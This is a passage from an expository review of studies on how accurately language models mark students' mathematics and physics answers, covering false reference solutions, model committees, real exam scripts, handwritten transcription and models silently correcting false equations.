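The same five models also marked 771 answers to Durham examination questions, for which no solutions were available. Their errors ranged from 0.20 to 0.25, about double the blind errors in the table. These questions typically carried three to six marks and needed longer derivations. Each answer also had only one human marker, the person who had set the question, so some of the extra error may be the human's.

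Yeadon and colleagues looked at cases where all five models completely disagreed with the human mark. Marking blind, all five gave full marks to 13 answers that humans had given zero. With the correct solution, that number fell to 2. The opposite error, where all five gave zero to an answer that humans had given full marks, rose from 9 cases to 12. One of these questions asked how much longer 100.0 metres is than 100.0 yards, and the correct solution was given as 9.4 yards. Every model gave zero to an answer of 9.361, which rounds to 9.4. GPT-4 had marked the untidy pulley solution in the same rigid way.

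One of the 13 wrong answers that the models accepted left out a term. The question asked for the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool measuring 28.0 m by 8.5 m, with water 1.8 m deep. GPT-3.5 gave the force from the water alone, 1,000 × 9.8 × 1.8 × 238 = 4,198,320 N. Adding the force from the air above the water brings the total to about 2.8 × 10⁷ N, nearly seven times as much. Yeadon and colleagues say that the models accepted mathematically flawed answers at face value, but the arithmetic in this answer is correct, so redoing it would not have exposed the error. A marker needed to know that "total" included the atmosphere, and the solution supplied that information.

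*Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), a study outside education, directly measured how often models accepted wrong answers to numerical questions about a type of solar cell. Qwen3-14B, a small open model, accepted about 46% of wrong answers without the answer key and about 10% with it.

### A deliberately false solution

Yeadon and colleagues made the false solutions by having DeepSeek-V3.2 corrupt the correct ones in one of five ways: shifting the answer by a factor of ten, flipping a sign, replacing a zero, swapping a multiple-choice option or doubling the main number. Every model marked much worse with a false solution than with no solution.

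Most of the harm came from marking correct answers wrong. Suppose the right answer is 12 N but the reference solution gives 120 N. A marker who defers to the reference takes the mark away from a student who wrote 12 N, while a student who wrote 15 N gets zero either way. A wrong answer gains a mark only if it repeats the error in the reference.

The figures fit this account. Humans gave full marks to 652 of the 1,151 answers. On those 652, the models' errors were about 0.04 to 0.12 when they marked blind or with the correct solution, and about 0.29 to 0.60 when they marked with a false one. For the model at 0.60, these answers add 0.34 to its error over the whole set. No model's total error was above 0.384, so the full-mark answers account for about nine-tenths of that model's error.

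The models did not always defer to the false solution. Yeadon and colleagues also report a rank correlation, which compares only the order in which two markers rank the answers. For Gemini 3 Pro, it fell from 0.85 in blind marking to 0.74 with the false solution. Many right answers must have kept their marks, or the correlation would have fallen much further.

The experiment does not clearly show a weakness peculiar to models. The models' prompt included instructions to mark by comparing the answer with the solution provided and to "be strict about what earns credit", though it also allowed credit for correct alternative methods. No human markers were given the same instructions and false solutions, and some might also have deferred to those solutions. Still, in five multi-mark cases, all five models gave zero to an answer that humans had marked as fully correct, and some of these answers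 were derivations with the working set out.

*Cliff* (2026), which describes a way of training models on their first mistake, includes a similar test. A correct reference solution made the judging model more accurate and better at locating the first error, while a deliberately incorrect one made it worse at both. The training method therefore uses a reference solution only after an automatic check confirms it is correct.

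### Averaging five models

Yeadon and colleagues also averaged the five models' marks, but this helped very little. On the 1,151 questions, the averaged mark had a blind error of 0.127, almost exactly the mean of the five separate errors and worse than Gemini 3 Pro's 0.092. On the examination questions, its blind error was 0.216, against 0.202 for Claude Opus 4.5.

On one-mark questions, the committee's average mark can't be more accurate than its models are on average. If an answer deserves the mark and four of the five models award it, the committee gives 0.8. Its error is 0.2, which is also the average error of the five models. A majority vote would have given the full mark, with no error. Yeadon and colleagues doubt that other ways of combining the marks would change their main conclusions, but a vote seems worth testing on short questions.

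A better use for the committee was to send the answers that the models disagreed about to a human. If humans correctly re-marked the 20% of answers with the widest spread of marks, the committee's total error would fall by 59%. The mean error on the remaining answers would be 0.065, compared with 0.127 for all answers before re-marking. Disagreement between the models had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the committee's error on these questions, but only 0.40 on the examination questions.

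Part of the 0.85 comes from averaging the models' marks. When four models are right and one is wrong, the average counts as an error of 0.2, although a majority vote would have been correct. Disagreement and error are therefore bound to go together. The method also misses every mistake that all the models share, as in the 22 blind cases where they unanimously gave full marks or zero against the human verdict.

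### Does a model mark well what it can solve?

A person who can't solve a problem will struggle to mark it without help, and the same may be true of a chatbot. To look for evidence of this, Mok and colleagues plotted the gap between GPT-4's marks and human marks against the human marks. GPT-4 had written the solutions, so a low human mark meant that it had solved the problem badly. Without the mark scheme, GPT-4's marks differed most from the human marks on the problems it had solved worst. With the scheme, this pattern nearly disappeared, as one would expect if the scheme made up for not being able to solve the problem.

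They also raised the objection that a marker who gave every solution a high mark would produce the same graph. The graph adds no information to the fitted lines. GPT-4's blind line was 0.56x + 42, and subtracting the human mark x gives −0.44x + 42, the line in the second graph. Any marker with a slope below 1 will show this "link", and one who gave every solution 90% without reading it would show an even stronger one.

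Mok and colleagues proposed a better test, in which GPT-4 would mark other models' poor solutions to problems it could solve itself. The 2025 blind marking comes close to this, because five of the six models marked solutions written by another model, GPT-4o. The table lists each model's average score as a solver across the three topics beside its blind marking results from Donaldson and colleagues.

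| Model | Solving score (%) | Blind marking error (points) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.2 | 21.0 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.0 | 18.3 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 88.8 | 17.7 | 0.27 |
| o1 | 89.2 | 17.5 | 0.33 |
| o3-mini-high | 96.3 | 13.9 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 97.0 | 13.3 | 0.29 |

When models marked without the mark scheme, the better solvers always had smaller marking errors. This order broke down when they had the mark scheme. For example, o1 then had the same error as GPT-4o despite being a much better solver. These results only loosely support the link between solving and marking, since stronger models tend to be better at many things besides solving physics problems. The objection also holds for some models. GPT-4o's blind line runs from 92% to 100%, so it did mark nearly everything high.

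In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models, mostly small or medium-sized open ones, solve problems and judge one another's answers without a reference answer. They scored the judges by balanced accuracy, on which a marker that gives every answer the same verdict gets only 50%. Better solvers were better judges overall. The correlation between solving and judging ability was above 0.9 on problems of medium difficulty, but on hard mathematics problems balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65%, even for the better solvers.

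It is hard to compare how well a model marks problems it can solve with how well it marks those it can't. Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026), in *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, had GPT-4 and GPT-5 solve problems and find the first wrong step, if any, in other solutions to them. On school word problems, GPT-4 correctly judged 48.6% of solutions where it had solved the problem and 6.6% where it hadn't. But it correctly judged 91% of the flawless solutions and only 5% of the flawed ones. A model that calls nearly every solution correct will mark well on the easy problems it can solve, because most solutions to those are correct.

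Some of the figures in that study also look wrong. GPT-5 solved only 30.5% of the harder problems, which is implausibly low for that model, so the scoring of its answers may have failed. In one example GPT-4 described the right error but gave the wrong step number, and the test counted that as a miss.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, show that differences in difficulty between questions can make a poor marker look excellent. Suppose an easy question and a hard one have equal numbers of answers, and 90% of the answers to the easy question are right but only 10% of the answers to the hard one. A marker who never reads the answers gives every answer to the easy question 9 out of 10 and every answer to the hard one 5. If we pick one right and one wrong answer at random, the right one has the higher mark 81% of the time and the same mark 18% of the time. But this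 marker can't tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, so Chen and colleagues compare right and wrong answers only within each question.

They also give a simple model of blind marking. The marker solves the problem privately, gets it right with probability c, and passes an answer only if it matches its own. If the question has k possible answers and the marker's mistakes are spread evenly among the wrong ones, the marker passes right answers with probability c and wrong answers with probability (1 − c)/(k − 1). With four options and c = 0.7, it passes 70% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. For a free-response calculation, k is huge, so two independent mistakes almost never match and the marker passes hardly any wrong answers.

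On this model, a poor solver should be a harsh marker, because its own wrong answer disagrees with nearly everything it marks, but the London chatbots were lenient. Private solving could explain this only if marker and solver make the same mistakes, a possibility that Chen and colleagues include. That could easily happen when GPT-4 marks its own work. But Claude and Gemini were even more lenient towards GPT-4's solutions, so either they shared its mistakes too or they passed work without solving the problem.

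The results of Zhou and colleagues fit this division. As problems got harder, the judges rejected more right answers, often because they compared them with a wrong answer they had worked out themselves. Their success at catching wrong answers did not change steadily with difficulty and depended much more on which model had written the answer. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong mathematics answers by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak solver, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak solvers tended to contradict themselves, while strong ones carried an early mistake through consistently. A judge's inability to solve a problem therefore explains its false rejections better than its false acceptances.

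Being able to solve a problem also doesn't guarantee good marking. ChatGPT-5.1 solved almost everything, but the line relating its marks to human marks puts work worth 20% at 44%, even with the mark scheme. On the imperfect handwritten scripts, Donaldson and colleagues report a correlation of −0.68 between solving accuracy on text problems and marking error. Only five models marked those scripts, and with so few, a correlation at least that strong would occur by chance about one time in five.

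### AI answers in place of students' work

Tests with AI-written answers can show that a model over-marks weak solutions or follows a false reference, but not how often either would happen in a real class, because that depends on which mistakes the students make.

The London lines are also least certain at the low end, where the over-marking is worst. On the 18 problems, GPT-4o scored 83% in mechanics, 87% in quantum mechanics and 58% in electromagnetism, so most of the low marks probably come from a few electromagnetism problems, each with three solutions that may share a mistake. The Durham set has many wrong answers, but most of its questions carry only one or two marks and involve little derivation.

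Yeadon and colleagues advise treating their agreement figures for these questions as an upper limit for real students' work, since AI answers may better match the patterns the models have learned. Zhou and colleagues' findings suggest the opposite for at least some scripts. If a student's mistakes resemble those of a weak solver, with slips and contradictions on the page, a model may detect them more easily than another model's polished errors.

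## Marking real students' examination scripts

Mao and colleagues tested whether models mark students' work as well as they mark AI-written work. Their benchmark, RealMath-Eval, contains 224 solutions that high-school students wrote in assessments in September and October 2025, with 16 solutions to each of 14 problems on topics such as trigonometry, sequences and derivatives. Four models marked every solution against a reference solution with step-by-step marks, and the table compares their marks with an expert's. The last column gives the same models' results on AI-written solutions to the same problems.

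| Model | Exactly the expert's mark | Out by 2 or more | Out by 5 or more | Out by 2 or more, AI-written work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% | 2.2% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% | 7.6% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% | 11.2% | 43.4% |

A second human marked a random 50 of the students' scripts. The two humans agreed exactly on 82% of them, and the mean squared error of 0.18 implies that they differed by exactly one mark on the other nine. With only 50 scripts, the true rate of gaps of two marks or more between humans could be as high as about 6%, but that is still far below the best model's 26%.

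Mao and colleagues print four cases, each with a problem worth 14 marks, so a two-mark gap in these cases is a seventh of the total. They chose scripts to cover a wide range of performance, and a class with more perfect scripts would probably have fewer large gaps.

### Why students' errors might be harder to mark

Seven small open models, prompted to answer as high-school students, wrote the AI solutions, and the human experts marked these too. The two sets were of similar quality, with 59 very weak scripts among the students' and 68 among the models', but Gemini 3 Pro's rate of large errors was more than twice as high on the students' work. This supports Yeadon and colleagues' advice to treat agreement on AI answers as an upper limit. DeepSeek-V3.2 marked both sets badly, and chance could explain the five-point difference between its results on the two.

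Mao and colleagues suggest that students' errors are more varied than AI errors and less predictable to a model. To measure variety, they ran the passages where solutions lost marks through an embedding model, which gives similar passages similar lists of numbers. The AI passages were about 35% closer to their nearest neighbours than the students' were.

Some of that closeness must come from how the researchers produced the AI solutions. Each small model wrote two or three solutions to the same problem, some with almost no randomness, so the same mistake was likely to recur. The sixteen student solutions to each problem had no such duplication. When the researchers removed the Qwen models, the AI passages were only 15% closer, or 9% with a different embedding model.

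To measure predictability, the researchers gave Qwen3-8B a solution up to a certain step and recorded its probabilities for the next token. A step's score was the highest probability for any token that appeared in it. The scores averaged 0.11 for students' errors and 0.33 for AI errors. However, a longer step contains more tokens, so it has more chances of a high score. Perplexity, a standard measure of how surprising a text is to a model, averages over all the tokens instead. Students' work was less predictable by this measure too, with perplexity 1.6 to 5.4 times as high, depending on the model.

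The researchers then had a model rewrite the students' steps in textbook style, and the average score fell from 0.11 to 0.06. They conclude that untidy style doesn't explain the gap. But textbook prose written by a model ought to be easier for another model to predict, so the score may be measuring something other than the students' reasoning.

Both measurements compare averages across the two sets of scripts. They can't show whether the least predictable student scripts also have the largest marking errors, as they should if unpredictability causes bad marking. A simpler possible cause is that students skip steps and the marker has to decide what an unwritten step is worth. Rewriting in textbook style would not help with that, because the researchers' prompt told the model not to add missing steps. Of 72 badly marked scripts, 64 were still out by two marks or more after the rewriting.

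### The script that got 2 from the expert and 11 from Gemini

Gemini 3 Pro's score was off by two or more marks on 64 student scripts. A model sorted these cases by cause, and people corrected its sorting. Of these cases, 26 were about how heavily to penalise a slip and the work that followed it, 20 were about gaps in the logic, and 18 were about skipped steps or unusual presentation.

The sorting prompt limits what we can conclude from these numbers. Most of its categories describe a strict human and a lenient model, and it allowed the hallucination category only when a difference in strictness couldn't explain the gap. If Gemini made a false statement about algebra and also gave a generous mark, the case could easily have been sorted under generosity.

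One of the 26 was a trigonometry problem worth 14 marks. Students had to simplify a function f(x), find f(0), the period and the intervals where f increases, and prove an inequality for x between −π/4 and π/4. In one script, the student replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x. The expert gave the script two marks for the first part and none for the second. Gemini correctly identified the mistake in its rationale but gave the script 11 marks in total.

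A function that fits the details in Gemini's rationale shows how so much could survive this mistake, though the examination may have used a different one:

f(x) = √3 cos(2x − π/3) − 2 sin x cos x

The first term expands to (√3/2) cos 2x + (3/2) sin 2x. Subtracting sin 2x gives the correct simplification, and subtracting 2 sin 2x gives the student's version, g(x):

f(x) = (√3/2) cos 2x + ½ sin 2x

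g(x) = (√3/2) cos 2x − ½ sin 2x

The functions f and g differ only in a sign, so their graphs are mirror images in the y-axis. Both functions equal √3/2 at x = 0 and have period π. They also have the same minimum of −½ between −π/4 and π/4, because that interval is symmetric about zero. The intervals of increase are the only results the student needed that differ. The correct function increases from −5π/12 to π/12 and the student's from −7π/12 to −π/12, each repeating every π.

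Gemini called the shared minimum a coincidence. It gave full credit for f(0) and the period, and partial credit for later steps because it judged the student's logic still valid. This is very generous for the inequality, since a proof about g does not establish anything about f unless the student also points out the symmetry.

Two marks out of 14 is severe by the standards of an examination board that allows follow-through. But the reference solution used cumulative marks, and in the prompt "3 points" meant that all steps up to there were correct. Under that rule, credit stops at the student's second line. The prompt also included an instruction to credit correct reasoning, so Gemini had some basis for both a low mark and a higher one.

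### Missing an error and excusing it

Gemini noticed the false step in the trigonometry script but excused it, meaning that it took off few marks or none. A marker can also over-mark because it missed the error and accepted the false step as right. The marks alone can't distinguish these two cases, but a comment that mentions the error shows that the marker noticed it.

A teacher can deal with errors that the model notices but excuses by changing the rules for partial credit, but this won't help with errors the model misses. Students are also better off when an error is excused than when it is missed, because they can still learn from the comment what went wrong.

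In another printed case, the student had to add the powers of 4 from 4⁰ to 4ⁿ⁻¹, along with the numbers from 1 to n, but left out 4⁰. Gemini pointed out the missing term but still gave four marks out of seven for that part. It gave 10 out of 14 overall, while the expert gave 5.

In the other two cases, Gemini gave credit for work that wasn't on the page. One student wrote that two sides of a triangle satisfy a + c = 6 and then, citing the law of cosines, that a = b = c = 3. The student left out a short piece of algebra. With b = 3 and an angle of 60°, the law gives 9 = a² + c² − ac = 36 − 3ac, so ac = 9 and both sides are 3. Gemini gave 14 out of 14, and its stated reason was that citing the law implied this step. The expert gave 9.

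The other student was looking for the conditions that make a sequence geometric. The printed working ends with "a = 1" and never gives the common ratio q, but Gemini credited the student with finding both a₁ = 1 and q = 4. The ratio is correct, but crediting it to the student is hallucinated algebra. Gemini gave this script 7 marks and the expert gave it 1.

Mao and colleagues conclude from the trigonometry and dropped-term cases that Gemini's scoring policy was more at fault than its ability to find errors. This fits poorly with their other explanation, that students' errors are hard to mark because they are surprising to a model. If that were so, the model should often miss the errors, but in these cases Gemini described them accurately.

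Their attempts to improve the prompt also suggest that detection was not the main problem. Telling the model to verify every step before scoring raised the rate of large errors from 28.7% to 34.8%, though the rise could be due to chance. Showing Gemini two marked scripts for the same problem brought the rate down only to 26.0%.

*LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (Sapkota and Murshed, 2026) compared two marking policies. Six models, including ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 versions, marked about 28 discrete mathematics scripts with a strict prompt, which required complete justification, and a liberal one, which gave credit for valid ideas despite imperfect notation or wording. The models were often harsher than the human markers with the strict prompt, and all six came closer to the human marks with the liberal one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average error on the exam total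 fell from 12.7 points to 8.0, but the correlation between its totals and the human totals also fell, from 0.58 to 0.34. The liberal prompt therefore improved the general level of Gemini's marks without making it better at telling strong scripts from weak ones.

### Handwritten university mathematics

*Evaluating GPT-4 at Grading Handwritten Solutions in Math Exams* (Caraeni, Scarlatos and Lan, 2025) reports an early trial in which GPT-4o marked 18 students' probability examinations. Even when given the correct answers and the mark scheme, GPT-4o tended to give full marks to faulty solutions of a problem on Chebyshev's inequality, often because it couldn't find the wrong step.

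*Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study of calculus quizzes at the University of California, Irvine. GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from April 2025, first transcribed each answer, occasionally correcting a student's mistake without flagging the change. It then marked the transcript using reference solutions and a mark scheme. Across 3,945 answers, its marks averaged 0.40 points lower than the teaching assistants', and they were lower on nine of the ten quizzes. Depending on the quiz, 68% to 86% of its marks were within one point of the teaching assistant's.

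The model was therefore slightly harsh overall, unlike most of the models that marked AI-written physics solutions. Yu and colleagues attribute the larger negative gaps mainly to transcription errors and lenient assistants. A misread symbol usually makes correct work look wrong, so transcription errors could also lower the average and hide some over-marking.

More than twenty reviewers, from high-school students to graduate students, then checked the model's marks and comments on 3,851 answers. They judged 79.8% of its evaluations fully correct, 9.6% acceptable and 10.7% incorrect. Apart from transcription errors, the model's main mistakes were penalising valid methods that weren't in the mark scheme and being too lenient when an explanation followed the familiar steps but the reasoning was wrong. The true error rate may be higher than 10.7%, because seeing the model's output may have influenced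 the reviewers.

One large gap between the model's and the assistant's marks in the same course arose because the model excused errors. Students had to find the local maximum values of x/(x² + 9). The derivative is zero at x = 3 and x = −3, and the maximum value is 1/6, at x = 3. One student made mistakes in the derivative, found only x = 3, didn't justify that it was a maximum and never calculated the value. The model listed all these faults and gave 5 points, while the assistant gave 2. The model's scheme gave separate credit for each stage, whereas the assistant's had only a few possible scores. Yu and colleagues consider both marks defensible.

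A Belgian study of newer models, *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (Schaus and Ronval, 2026), offers better evidence about missed errors. It used 1,752 scripts from the June 2026 engineering entrance examination at UCLouvain. For each question, the model marked each criterion on a list as met or not met, and ordinary software added up the marks. Across the four papers, Gemini 3.8 Flash had a mean absolute error of 4.7% to 7.1% of the total. Its average mark ranged from 3.4 percentage points below the human average to 1.1 above it.

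GLM 5.3 Flash, a smaller open model, over-marked the calculus paper by 9.7 points on average. On the fitted lines, a calculus script worth 20% would get about 31% from GLM and 21% from Gemini. Schaus and Ronval found from the models' justifications that GLM was more likely than Gemini to accept an intermediate step because the formula looked right, even when the algebra or the limit was wrong. GLM missed errors that Gemini found, and a difference in marking policy is unlikely to explain the gap because both models had the same criteria and instructions.

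Gemini 3.8 Flash did far better here than Gemini 3 Pro did on RealMath-Eval. It is a newer model, and a list of criteria leaves less room for generous marking than a single overall mark. The Belgian figures are also for whole papers, where errors on different questions can cancel out. Even so, with a pass mark of 50%, 8% to 15% of scripts on each paper would have switched between pass and fail, nearly all of them borderline.

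### Physics olympiad scripts and who gets selected

In *Large-scale AI grading of handwritten physics assessments*, Pathak, Tiwary and colleagues (2026) looked at how AI marking affects selection. GPT-5.5 marked 350 scripts from a national theory examination in India's physics olympiad programme, five papers from each of 26 candidates at a final selection camp, and 40 university scripts on quantum mechanics. It had the official mark schemes, which set out rules for partial credit and errors carried forward.

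GPT-5.5 marked everything twice. For the second round, the researchers told it to work page by page and locate the evidence for each mark, and they made the criteria more explicit for three questions or parts of questions. Its total marks correlated with the official totals at 0.91 to 0.97 in the first round and 0.93 to 0.96 in the second. The table shows how many of the examiners' top candidates were also among GPT-5.5's.

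| Group | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| National examination, top 10 | 3 | 7 |
| National examination, top 40 | 31 | 31 |
| Selection camp, top 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Selection camp, top 10 | 9 | 9 |

The top five students at the camp form the national team. GPT-5.5 had the same top five as the examiners, in a different order, so it would have picked the same team. Each camp total combines five papers, which gives errors more chance to cancel out. The national examination decides which 35 to 40 students go to the camp. If GPT-5.5's marks had decided 40 places, nine students would have lost theirs to students whom the examiners ranked lower, despite the high correlation.

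In the first round, GPT-5.5 over-marked all four sets of totals (the camp's theory and experimental papers count separately). On average, it over-marked derivations by 4.8 percentage points and written explanations by 13.3. In the second round, these figures fell to 2.3 and 4.3, but the model still gave some credit to 20% of the question parts that examiners had given zero. Pathak and colleagues found that it sometimes gave marks for plausible symbols or diagrams, and for a correct-looking final answer after seriously flawed reasoning.

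One student's graph of temperature against entropy curved the wrong way, but in the first round GPT-5.5 gave it the mark for the correct shape, despite having the model solution. When the researchers wrote the required curvature into the mark scheme, GPT-5.5 stopped giving that mark in the cases they had identified. More explicit criteria can therefore help a model find errors as well as decide how many marks to deduct for them.

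A marker can also be right to excuse an error. One student derived the correct energy formula but copied it into the answer box with a factor of 2 wrong. GPT-5.5 noted the slip and gave full credit for the working, as the examiners had.

The improvement in the second round may not fully carry over to a new examination, because the researchers revised the instructions after studying disagreements on these same scripts. GPT-5.5's confidence was also an imperfect guide to which marks needed checking. On the camp papers, it was highly confident about 1,724 of 1,898 question parts and didn't flag them for review, but 87 of those marks differed from the official mark by more than one point.

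### When human markers disagree

The two humans in RealMath-Eval agreed unusually well. At Irvine, two reviewers using the same mark scheme agreed exactly on only about 45% of 171 answers. In *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026), two experts agreed exactly on 32.3% of 65 answers, and the best models' marks correlated with the reconciled human marks at least as well as the two experts' marks did with each other. Gemini's 38% exact agreement on RealMath-Eval is similar to these human figures but far below the 82% for the humans in RealMath-Eval. The fair comparison is with humans who marked the same scripts, and on RealMath-Eval the models did clearly worse than those humans.

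That comparison may still favour the humans somewhat, since they probably shared unwritten conventions about how much credit to give after a mistake, while the models had only the prompt. Written criteria help humans too. Pathak and colleagues cite a study by Tang, Ambrose and Cheng in which four instructors marked physics answers. Their agreement on answers of middling quality was 0.28 with a general mark scheme and 0.89 with a checklist, where 1 is perfect agreement.

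On shorter school questions, models can match human markers. Fox, Samra and Jung (2026), in *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*, used mock examinations from their company, Medly AI, in which two examiners marked every answer. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical marks, and counts large gaps more heavily than small ones. In mathematics, the two examiners' agreement with each other was 0.84, while Gemini 3.5 Flash's agreement with each of them averaged 0.86. A model can agree with the examiners more than they agree with each other because both examiners make occasional slips. The models returned only a number, so the study did not test whether their comments would have been right.

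Official marks also contain plain mistakes. At UCLouvain, examiners sometimes clicked "100% correct" for a blank answer because that option was next to "question not answered". Students reported errors that lowered their marks but not errors that raised them, so most of the remaining errors were in their favour. This could make an accurate model look slightly harsh, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did mark below the humans on three of the four papers.

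Competent markers can disagree about what mark the trigonometry script deserves, which makes it hard to say how much over-marking comes from excused errors. But they have no reasonable grounds to disagree about whether 2 sin x cos x equals 2 sin 2x. Measuring missed errors therefore requires having experts label the false steps and comparing their labels with what the model wrote about those steps.

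## Reading the page: when a model writes down what the student should have written

On a calculus quiz at Irvine, a student had to find the limit of (x² − x − 6)/|x − 3| as x approaches 3 from above. For x greater than 3 the fraction simplifies to x + 2, so the limit is 5. The student substituted 3 but wrote 3 + 2 = 6. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini transcribe the page three times. Two transcriptions kept the 6, but the third had 3 + 2 = 5, so anyone marking from it would have had no error to find.

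This is over-correction. The Irvine system at least produced a transcription that a person could check against the page, whereas a chatbot that reads and marks a photograph in one step may not produce one.

Yu and colleagues then added "Do not correct any math or logical error or typos" to the prompt. The model kept the 6 in every further run on that page, but it still corrected something in fewer than 2% of all their samples. In one such case, a student adding up terms of the form 2ⁿ⁻¹/3ⁿ⁺³ wrote the denominator of the n = 4 term as 3⁴⁻¹. The model transcribed it as 3⁴⁺³, which is what the formula gives. The samples include some with no mistake to correct, so the rate among faulty solutions must be higher.

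Context also helps a model to read. Another student wrote 1 − 2/3 with a minus sign so faint that the expression could be read as the mixed number 1⅔, and GPT-4.1-mini used the surrounding lines to identify it as a subtraction. On 171 difficult solutions, 84% of its transcriptions were good enough to mark from, compared with 55% for Mathpix, a program that transcribes more literally. But the model sometimes filled a blank answer box with a complete solution. Yu and colleagues reduced this by printing the words "Solution" and "Final Answer" inside the boxes.

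### False equations in real handwriting

A changed digit could also be an ordinary misreading, since a badly written 6 can look like a 5 whatever the sum. In *DiploMat* (November 2026), Kawakatsu and Ishiyama found a way to distinguish the two causes. They took pen strokes recorded for CROHME, a series of competitions in recognising handwritten mathematics, and assembled each writer's digits into equations with one wrong digit, such as 37 × 9 = 533, where the true product is 333. They then asked models to transcribe the images. A repair is a transcription that turns the false equation into the true one, in this case by writing 333.

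To predict how many repairs would happen by accident, the study measured how often each model confused one digit with another on images where a handwritten triangle replaced the operator. These images contain no arithmetic, so a model that reads a 5 as a 3 has misread it rather than corrected it.

Suppose a model reads each digit correctly 99% of the time and reads a 5 as a 3 0.2% of the time. It repairs 37 × 9 = 533 by accident if it reads the 5 as a 3 and the other five digits correctly, which has a probability of 0.99⁵ × 0.002, or 0.0019. The probability that it misreads at least one of the six digits is 1 − 0.99⁶, or 0.0585. So about 3% of its misreadings of this equation should be accidental repairs (0.0019 / 0.0585). Kawakatsu and Ishiyama add up these shares over all the misreadings that keep the operator and the number of digits to get E, the expected number of repairs, and compare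 it with O, the number observed.

GPT-6 Luna, for example, read 300 false equations three times each. It made 31 repairs in those 900 readings, while 4.0 were expected from its digit confusions, so O/E is about 7.7. A model met the researchers' criterion if the 95% interval for its ratio lay entirely above 2. This margin prevents a model from passing merely because the researchers underestimated E by up to half.

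| Model | Repairs observed | Repairs expected | O/E (95% interval) | Readings repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 30 | 2.4 | 12.7 (4.6–38.3) | 3.3% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 61 | 4.0 | 15.2 (6.8–28.9) | 6.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 41 | 6.2 | 6.6 (3.6–12.3) | 4.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58 | 8.0 | 7.3 (4.0–11.4) | 6.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 72 | 3.7 | 19.5 (9.1–32.6) | 8.0% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 62 | 3.4 | 18.4 (6.8–57.3) | 6.9% |
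| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 49 | 5.4 | 9.1 (4.7–23.0) | 5.4% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 8 | 3.8 | 2.1 (0.3–9.3) | 0.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B | 24 | 3.0 | 7.9 (3.8–20.9) | 2.7% |
| Molmo2-O-7B | 26 | 2.3 | 11.1 (5.3–23.9) | 2.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 31 | 4.0 | 7.7 (3.7–15.3) | 3.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10 | 2.9 | 3.5 (0.8–7.5) | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 1.6 | 6.8 (2.1–28.1) | 1.2% |

Of the ten open models, all but GLM-4.6V-Flash met the criterion. GPT-6 Luna also met it, although its transcriptions were erratic and only a third of its readings of true equations had the form of an equation. The result for GPT-6.1 Sol is inconclusive because it misread so few digits that its ten repairs are compatible with both no effect and a sevenfold one. Claude Opus 5.5 passed narrowly, in a run the researchers added after seeing the other results.

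Sol and Claude each transcribed about 94% of the true equations exactly, but only 86% and 83% of the false ones. Repairs account for about one percentage point of each gap, so most of the extra errors on false equations were other kinds of changes.

The researchers first used a test that ignored how often each model misreads digits, and it failed. They then switched to the comparison with digit confusions, set the criterion, and tested it on new equations in other people's handwriting. The table shows the results of that later test, so the measure was not chosen to fit them.

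People and specialised software rarely make this mistake. Two authors transcribed 60 of the false equations without knowing which ones were false, and none of their misreadings produced the true equation. Four programs built only to recognise handwritten mathematics made 3 such corrections in 1,600 readings. The effect disappeared when the researchers used inequalities made false by one digit. Many digits would make such an inequality true, so the arithmetic doesn't determine which one belongs there.

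If a fifth of a class's answers were wrong, the open models, at their repair rates, would turn between 2 and 16 of every 1,000 answers from wrong to right. That is a small share, but each would be a false acceptance that checking the transcription for consistency would not reveal.

### The same digit in two equations

Kawakatsu and Ishiyama also put the same image of a digit into two equations. For example, a handwritten 5 might end both 21 + 4 = 25, which is correct, and 21 + 2 = 25, which should end in 3. All ten open models wrote the alternative digit more often when it would have made the equation correct, by 2 to 29 percentage points. When the researchers asked only for the last digit, with the whole equation still in view, the difference shrank to between 0 and 4 points.

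They then asked for the digit followed by the equation in one reply. Up to 14% of a model's replies to the misleading images named the written digit correctly but put the other digit in the equation. The reverse happened in at most 1.4%. So in many of these cases, the model could read the digit but replaced it when writing the equation.

Qwen3.5-9B's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an image, support this. A simple classifier trained on these activations identified the written digit in 99% of the misleading images, but the model wrote the correct digit in only 57% of its transcriptions.

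Unclear handwriting still plays some part. The alternative digit in these tests was the digit that models most often confuse with the written one. When the alternative was random, the effect was about a third smaller, though still present in nine of the ten models. In the main test, about half of the 431 repairs by open models involved digits that the same model had read correctly every time when shown them without the operator and equals sign.

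When the researchers gave the models the same 300 false equations as text and told them to copy them exactly, no model repaired more than 0.7%, and five repaired none. The standard image prompt had no such instruction, so a fairer comparison is a later image run in which the models were told to transcribe exactly what was written, where repairs still reached 6.2%. The image must matter, because a habit of correcting sums wherever they appear can't explain that difference.

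Longer reasoning didn't remove the effect in Qwen3.8-27B, the only model tested that way. Its O/E was 10.7 with thinking mode on and 8.9 with it off, a difference well within the uncertainty.

### Photographs of longer solutions

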